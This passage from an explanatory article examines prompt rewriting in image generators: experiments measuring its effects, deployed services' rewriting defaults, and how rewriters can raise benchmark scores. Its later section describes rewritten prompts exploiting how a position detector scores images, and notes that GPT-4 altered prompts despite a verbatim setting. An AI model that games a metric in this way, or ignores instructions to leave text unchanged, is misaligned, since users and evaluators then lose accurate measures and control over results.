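The first bracket keeps the prompts fixed and changes the generator, which raised similarity by 0.0084, or 51 per cent of the total. The second keeps DALL-E 3 fixed and changes the prompts, which added 0.0079, or about 48 per cent. The experiment assigned users to generators at random, so a systematic difference between the two sets of prompts must come from working with different generators. DreamSim gave a similar split, 54 and 45 per cent.

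The equal split is uncertain because the true effect of the adapted prompts (p = 0.024) could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.001 to 0.015. GPT-4 also changed some prompts in the DALL-E 3 replays despite the verbatim setting, so the part of the gain attributed to the better generator includes the effect of some light rewriting.

Prompts written for DALL-E 3 brought no detectable benefit on DALL-E 2. The older generator apparently couldn't make use of the extra detail.

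GPT-4 also made prompts more detailed, but its additions lowered the similarity to the target. Unlike the participants, it couldn't see the target. In a side test, Jahani and colleagues showed the targets to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and had it write prompts to recreate them. On the target that participants copied best, GPT-4V's prompts averaged a similarity of 0.944, compared with 0.892 for the participants. On the target that participants copied worst, they averaged 0.669, while GPT-4V averaged at least 0.734 on every target. The participants' averages include their early and careless attempts, so this isn't a fair comparison of people and software. But it suggests that the hidden rewriting failed because GPT-4 lacked information about the target, and that a language model can write a good prompt when it has that information.

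Jahani and colleagues didn't replay the prompts from the rewritten system, so the 58 per cent figure combines the direct effect of GPT-4's changes with any effect on how participants wrote. Prompt length didn't differ detectably between the two versions of DALL-E 3, which makes a large change in behaviour less likely. Sending the verbatim group's prompts through the full rewriter would isolate the direct effect.

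### Logos instead of targets

In the summer of 2025, Jahani and colleagues ran a second experiment with the same three systems but no target image. The 1,857 participants in the analysis designed logos from short briefs. One brief, for a family-owned brewery in Vermont, required a pine tree, hops and barley.

GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model that accepts images, compared pairs of logos and chose the one that better satisfied the brief. After nearly 21 million comparisons, a Bradley–Terry model converted the wins and losses into a strength $\beta$ for each logo. In the usual form of this model,

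$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}.$$

DALL-E 3 with verbatim prompts raised the average strength by 0.81 over DALL-E 2. The better generator accounted for about 93 per cent of this gain, and users' adapted prompts accounted for the other 7 per cent. Rewriting the prompts increased the advantage by 3.2 per cent, with an interval from −5.6 to 12.1 per cent. On the usual scale, a logo made with rewriting would win about 50.7 per cent of comparisons with an otherwise equal logo made without it. The paper's abstract says that well-aligned rewriting can "modestly improve performance", but this result doesn't establish any improvement because the interval includes zero.

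The contrast with the copying experiment fits the idea that unrequested additions mainly harm users who have a particular picture in mind. But the comparison is rough, because the two experiments took place 18 months apart and used different scores, and OpenAI may have changed the rewriter in between.

The logo scores also don't measure whether participants got what they wanted. Some may have imagined a particular design, but the judge scored the logos only against the brief. Human raters wouldn't have solved this. Jahani and colleagues had people compare about 19,000 pairs, and for several briefs the raters agreed no more often than chance.

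### Would an optimized loop have done better?

GPT-4 wrote its rewrites without seeing an image or a score. Testing many versions, as OPT2I and RATTPO do, should recover part of the loss. In the shopping example, a search scored against the participant's prompt would tend to reject a rewrite whose images lacked black gloves. It might also find a wording that produced the gloves more reliably.

The prompt about the pandemic doesn't mention the colour of the basket, and optimization wouldn't reveal it. A loop that adds little, like OPRO with its description of DSG, would at least add fewer wrong details. RATTPO, which searches for additions, could move even further from the target than GPT-4 did. How much of the original loss a loop would recover depends on how much of it came from contradictions, which nobody has measured.

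Newer language models should also introduce fewer contradictions, since Kim and colleagues found almost none in searches with a 2026 model. A newer generator could make additions more or less harmful. If it follows instructions more closely, it will more reliably draw both the red basket the participant described and the wicker the rewriter added. Even the 2025 logo experiment used DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, so it can't show which effect is larger in current generators.

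Another problem is that GPT-4 still changed 59 per cent of the prompts in the verbatim setting. On a scale where 100 means identical wording, the prompts averaged 77 for similarity to their rewrites, compared with 44 under full rewriting. The experiment therefore compared light rewriting with heavy rewriting. If the light changes also did harm, the total harm from rewriting is larger than the measured 0.0095. This affects the estimate for GPT-4's rewriter but gives no reason to expect more or less from an optimized loop.

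Copying a visible picture is also an unusually strict test of a prompt rewriter, because participants knew every detail they wanted and had a cash incentive to match it. Any rewriter, optimized or not, would look better with users who have only a vague idea of what they want.

Hidden optimization could make it harder for users to learn how their wording affects the image. If a user changes one word and the loop starts a new search, the winning rewrite may also have a different setting and camera angle, so she can't tell what effect her change had. A trained rewriter that makes the same kinds of changes each time would be easier to anticipate, and showing her the rewritten prompt would help with either method.

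Researchers could test an optimization loop without recruiting anyone, because Jahani and colleagues have made their data available. They could take one verbatim prompt from each of 300 participants, run the search, and compare new images from the original and winning prompts with the target. At about 400 images per search, this would take 120,000 images, while the copying experiment generated more than 300,000. If the change in similarity varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.05, its average would have a standard error of about 0.003, small enough to detect a loss as large as GPT-4's. If the consistency score rose while similarity to the target fell, that would show that the search had matched the prompt's wording at the expense of what the user intended.

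### Asking the user

The participants could have told GPT-4 what colour the basket was. *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (2024) describes a system that asks users for such details. It keeps a belief graph, an explicit record of its estimates of what the image should contain and how uncertain each estimate is. These include estimates of the objects, their attributes, the layout and the style.

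The system asks only for information the user hasn't already supplied, and it chooses questions whose answers should reduce its uncertainty about the image. For "Image of a rabbit near a cat", it might ask, "What kind of rabbit?" It updates the graph with the answer and then chooses the next question. The user can also correct the graph without waiting for a question.

Asking a user what they want can help more than finding a better paraphrase of their prompt. In the earlier bike example, only one image in ten from the original prompt suited the woman who wanted a small red bike, and the rewrite did worse. The system could instead have asked what kind of bike she wanted and added her answer to the prompt. If 90 per cent of the images then matched the original prompt and, independently, 90 per cent showed a small red bike, 81 per cent would suit her.

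The system still has to choose a useful question, and one strategy in *Proactive Agents* is to ask about whatever is most uncertain. If a bike is equally likely to be any of eight colours, its colour has $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of uncertainty, while an even choice between a child's bike and an adult's has 1 bit. The system would ask about colour first, even if the user cared only about size. A better rule would also estimate how much each detail matters to the user, which is harder to infer from a short prompt.

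Some users can't answer because they haven't decided. They may find it easier to react to an editable rewrite, where they can see "forest path" and delete it. The DALL-E 3 interface returned GPT-4's version of each prompt, and Jahani and colleagues recorded it, but none of the three systems showed it to participants, so it is unknown how much of the lost similarity people could have recovered by editing. A long rewrite takes time to read, and a user may not know which phrase caused the thing she dislikes. A belief graph lists the details separately, which should make the unwanted one easier to find.

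Letting the user choose among images in different settings requires even less writing, but her choice is ambiguous. If she picks a red bike in a forest over a blue one on a street, she may have liked the colour or the trees. Varying one detail at a time would make the choice clearer but would take more rounds.

Answering questions, editing rewrites and choosing among images all take time that users could spend adding missing details to their own prompts. A fair experiment would therefore give every group the same number of minutes and compare each method with ordinary verbatim prompting. Target images would suit tests of questions and editable rewrites, but a choice of images may be most useful to people without a clear target, so the experiment would also need users who judge the results for themselves.

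Answers can also improve a search loop by changing the questions it uses to score images. If the woman adds that the bike should be small, red and on a city pavement, there are six DSG questions instead of three. The mountain bike on the forest path then scores 0.5 instead of 1, so the search will favour rewritten prompts that produce a small red bike on a city pavement.

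## Deployed services and benchmark entries that rewrite prompts

In Jahani and colleagues' copying experiment, prompt rewriting, which DALL-E 3 applied by default, removed an estimated 58 per cent of the model's advantage over its predecessor. Microsoft retired DALL-E 3 from its Azure cloud service on 4 March 2026, but several newer services still rewrite prompts by default.

The settings in the table come from developer documentation from OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX generators, and from Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* and Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-Image API reference*. The row for FLUX.2 pro comes from Replicate, which hosts other developers' models.

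| Model or service | Documentation as of | Rewrites by default | Customer can switch it off | Customer can see the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 on Azure | March 2026 (retired) | Yes | No | Yes |
| GPT Image tool | November 2026 | Yes | No setting listed | Yes |
| Imagen 3 and 4 | March 2026 | Yes | Yes | Only for prompts under 30 words |
| Qwen-Image 2.0 | November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Not in the standard response |
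| FLUX.2 pro on Replicate | Undated | No | Off unless requested | Not stated |
| FLUX.2 klein | Undated | No | No rewriter | No rewriter |

These defaults show how common rewriting is as an initial setting, but not how many customers change that setting or how many of the people who receive the images know about the rewriting.

### What customers can see and change

The Responses API, which handles whole conversations, is one of two ways OpenAI lets programmers generate images. A general language model such as GPT-6 Astra receives the request and passes its own version to an image model. OpenAI states that the language model revises the prompt automatically "for improved performance" and returns the revised text with the image. The tool has options for settings such as size, quality and file format, but none turns off the revision. A programmer could ask the language model to leave the wording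 alone, but when Jahani and colleagues tried this with GPT-4, it still changed 59 per cent of prompts.

The other route, the Image API, sends the prompt straight to the image model. OpenAI's *Image generation* recommends it for generating a single image from one prompt. It should also be cheaper, because Responses API customers pay for the language model's work as well as the image. But OpenAI's *Images* reference page lists an optional field for a revised prompt on this route too, so programmers can't assume that it leaves the prompt unchanged.

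OpenAI's documentation gives a sample request for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The sample revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter and adds that both animals are "cute and friendly", in a warm style. The cuteness is an ordinary unrequested addition, but the scarf is harder to classify because the request could also mean that the cat has it. The otter is the likelier reading, and specifying it probably helps the generator, but a user who meant the cat would now get the wrong picture more reliably. She could still find the reason in the revised text and correct it in her next message.

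Programmers using Google's Imagen models could switch the rewriter off. If they left it on, the service returned the rewritten prompt only when the original had fewer than 30 words. Users who wrote longer prompts had presumably decided more of the picture themselves, but they couldn't check how the rewriter had changed their text. In Google's web console, a "Help me write" button showed the enhanced prompt in a box where users could edit it before generating an image, which participants in the copying experiment could not do.

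Google Cloud illustrates the programmers' version with a request for two paintings, in the style of Van Gogh, of a raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat. The service generated a separate rewrite for each painting. Separate rewrites could preserve more variety than OPT2I or RATTPO, which return one prompt for all of a user's images, but the two in this example are similar. Both specify a crisp white shirt, a bow tie, a background of blue, green and yellow, and dramatic shadows. The main difference in clothing is that one raccoon wears a tuxedo and the other a suit with a black jacket.

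These Imagen settings may already be obsolete. Google's *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* gives 17 August 2026 as the earliest shutdown date for all Imagen models and directs customers to the Gemini 3.x image models. The Imagen defaults don't show how the Gemini models handle prompts.

Alibaba's rewriter is the easiest to overlook. For most purposes, Alibaba Cloud recommends synchronous calls, which return a link to the image in a single exchange but don't return the rewritten prompt. In May 2026, Alibaba Cloud stated that only asynchronous calls, where the customer starts a job and collects the result later, return the rewritten text. A customer who follows the recommendation and leaves rewriting on, as it is by default, therefore never sees the prompt used to make the image. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Text-to-image*, users of the company's website can turn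 rewriting on themselves, so the default for programmers may not apply there.

Alibaba's own example shows how much the user misses. The original prompt asks in 13 words for a realistic orange cat, sitting, with a joyful expression, "lively and adorable". The rewrite has about 140 words and adds a living room, a half-open window, a garden outside and plants on the windowsill. It also has the cat sitting "calmly" and conveying relaxation, with a mouth that only "hints at" a joyful smile. A later phrase restores the liveliness, so the rewrite doesn't clearly contradict the prompt, but it weakens what the user asked for and adds many details of its own.

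Runware, a company that resells access to image models, reports that the newer Qwen-Image 3.0 also rewrites prompts by default and lets customers choose among rewriting modes. In Runware's example, the rewriter added a coiled rope, a lighthouse and a name on the boat to the prompt "a fishing harbour at dawn". Runware tells customers that with such a rewriter "you stop choosing what the detail is".

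Black Forest Labs says that FLUX.2 klein adds nothing to a prompt and advises users to describe the scene, including the lighting, in flowing prose. Other FLUX.2 models have an optional rewriter, which the company calls prompt upsampling. Cloudflare's *FLUX.2 [flex]* lists it among that model's adjustable controls. In the open-source library covered by Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*, programmers turn the rewriter on by setting a temperature, which controls how much the language model's wording varies between attempts. The recommended value, 0.15, is low, so repeated rewrites of one prompt should be similar.

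### What the rewriters are for

Alibaba Cloud says prompt rewriting adds 3 to 4 seconds in another of its image services. That is long enough for a language model to write one new prompt, whereas OPT2I needed 10 to 28 minutes for its hundreds of images, though on older hardware. A service this fast very probably doesn't run a search for each customer. If so, the main concern is how the developer trained or instructed the rewriter beforehand, rather than selection error on an individual prompt.

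OpenAI's documentation mentions "improved performance" without defining it. Google says its rewriter adds detail to obtain higher-quality images, and Alibaba says its rewriter "optimizes and polishes" the prompt. None of the three companies discloses in its documentation whether it trained the rewriter on a score, or on which one. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a rewriter's behavior comes from a consistency score, a model of human preferences, or simply an instruction to be descriptive.

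The companies also give different advice about faithfulness. Google Cloud warns that switching the rewriter off may affect how well the image resembles the user's prompt. Alibaba Cloud recommends switching it off for "tighter control over image details". Both can be right, because a detailed prompt may help the generator get the requested cat and its expression right while reducing the user's control over the room, which they didn't mention. Alibaba's advice implies that additions aren't harmless for everyone, contrary to the fourth assumption behind a higher score. Neither company supports its advice with measurements.

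Some rewriters have a purpose that no consistency score measures. Microsoft explained that the DALL-E 3 rewriter applied a "safety and quality" message to each prompt, partly to reduce requests for copyrighted characters, public figures and violent or sexual content. The content filter ran after the rewriting. If a user asked for a politician and the rewriter substituted an unnamed man in a suit, that would be a deliberate contradiction in the sense used here. The image would lose points on DSG even though the rewriter had worked as intended.

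Microsoft's other stated aim was to make images more diverse and better while "maintaining intent". In its example, "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline" grows from 6 words to 86, with a sunset, the Space Needle and a snow-covered Mount Rainier added. A user who wanted a grey morning would not agree that the rewrite maintained her intent, but the rewriter could not have inferred that preference from her prompt.

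Unlike the other companies discussed here, Tencent has published the reward used to train a prompt rewriter, so readers can examine that reward for flaws. The 2025 paper, *PromptEnhancer*, describes a rewriter for HunyuanImage 2.1 but doesn't establish that Tencent's image products use it by default. One of the paper's example rewrites names the cat from *Tom and Jerry*, the kind of character that Microsoft's safety guidance was meant to keep out. The same request could therefore become more specific on one service and less specific on another.

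### Benchmark scores of a generator with its rewriter

Defaults like these complicate comparisons between generators. A researcher who runs a benchmark on Qwen-Image 2.0 with default settings measures the generator and Alibaba's prompt-rewriting language model together. FLUX.2 klein receives each prompt as written, so part of any difference between the two scores may come from the rewriting. The researcher can repeat the Qwen-Image test with rewriting off, but OpenAI documents no way to turn it off in its tool.

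Published tests suggest that rewriting prompts can raise a model's score enough to change its ranking. With the original prompts, FLUX.1 scored 0.66 on GenEval and Stable Diffusion 3 scored 0.69. Rewriting only FLUX.1's prompts, with either GPT-4 or *RePrompt*'s trained rewriter, would have put it ahead.

GenEval's overall score is the average of six category scores, so a change in one category moves the overall score by a sixth as much.

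| Category | Contribution to GPT-4's gain | Contribution to *RePrompt*'s gain |
|---|---|---|
| Position | +0.055 | +0.073 |
| Attribute binding | +0.012 | +0.007 |
| Counting | −0.012 | +0.003 |
| Other three together | about +0.005 | about +0.017 |
| Overall | +0.06 | +0.10 |

Position accounts for almost all of GPT-4's gain and about three quarters of *RePrompt*'s. With GPT-4's rewriting, FLUX.1's total score rose from 0.66 to 0.72 but its counting became worse, so the higher total does not show a general improvement in accuracy.

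One possible explanation for the gain in position is that test prompts such as "a photo of a dog above a cow" are short and describe scenes that people rarely photograph. A generator that works best with full descriptions may fail on such a prompt but succeed once the rewrite adds a plausible scene. If so, users who write equally short prompts would benefit too.

The rewrite may instead raise the score because of how the detector works. *RePrompt* specifies a high angle, which makes a dog standing behind a cow appear higher in the picture. A program that compares the animals' positions in the frame could then count the dog as above the cow, though many people would say it is behind the cow, not above it.

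A third set of prompts would help to separate these explanations. People who know nothing about the scoring could expand each test prompt into a full description. If the generator scored as well with these descriptions as with the rewriter's prompts, terse wording was probably the problem. If the rewriter's prompts still scored much higher, they would contain something that ordinary descriptions lack, and a person would have to look at the images to see whether the gain came from better composition or a better fit to the detector. The result would not show what users want, because the benchmark prompts do not come from users.

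Question-based tests such as DPG-bench raise the same problem, and the risk is greater when the benchmark and the training reward share a design. *PromptEnhancer* uses one list of 24 categories both to define the reward and to organize its benchmark. In four categories, including hand actions and contact between bodies, the criteria also cover whether the bodies are well formed. A higher score in those categories could reflect better-drawn hands rather than a closer match to the prompt.

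Sample prompts in the same benchmark include Einstein looking at Hawking, a picture of Marie Curie and a *Game of Thrones* poster. A safety rewriter like DALL-E 3's might deliberately remove those names and so lower a service's score, even if the service's generator could draw every subject.

### What a fair report would list

A developer who publishes a benchmark score obtained with rewritten prompts should report the rewriter, its version and the instructions it received. The developer should also publish the rewritten prompts, because a language model may word them differently the next time. The developer's report should also state the reward used to train the rewriter and whether the training prompts resembled the benchmark's, as *RePrompt* does.

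Developers should report scores with and without the rewriter side by side for every category, using the same generator and the same number of images per prompt. If they tried several rewrites and kept the best, they should also report how many they tried, because the baseline should get the same number of attempts.

Readers also need to know which prompt the scorer received, because a score against the rewritten prompt can hide the loss of details that the rewrite dropped from the original, as it did for BeautifulPrompt.

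Benchmark reports on hosted services should also give the date and settings of the run. OpenAI shut down its gpt-image-1 model on 23 October 2026, about seven months after DALL-E 3 became unavailable on Azure. Nobody can now rerun a benchmark on either service to measure what its rewriter contributed.
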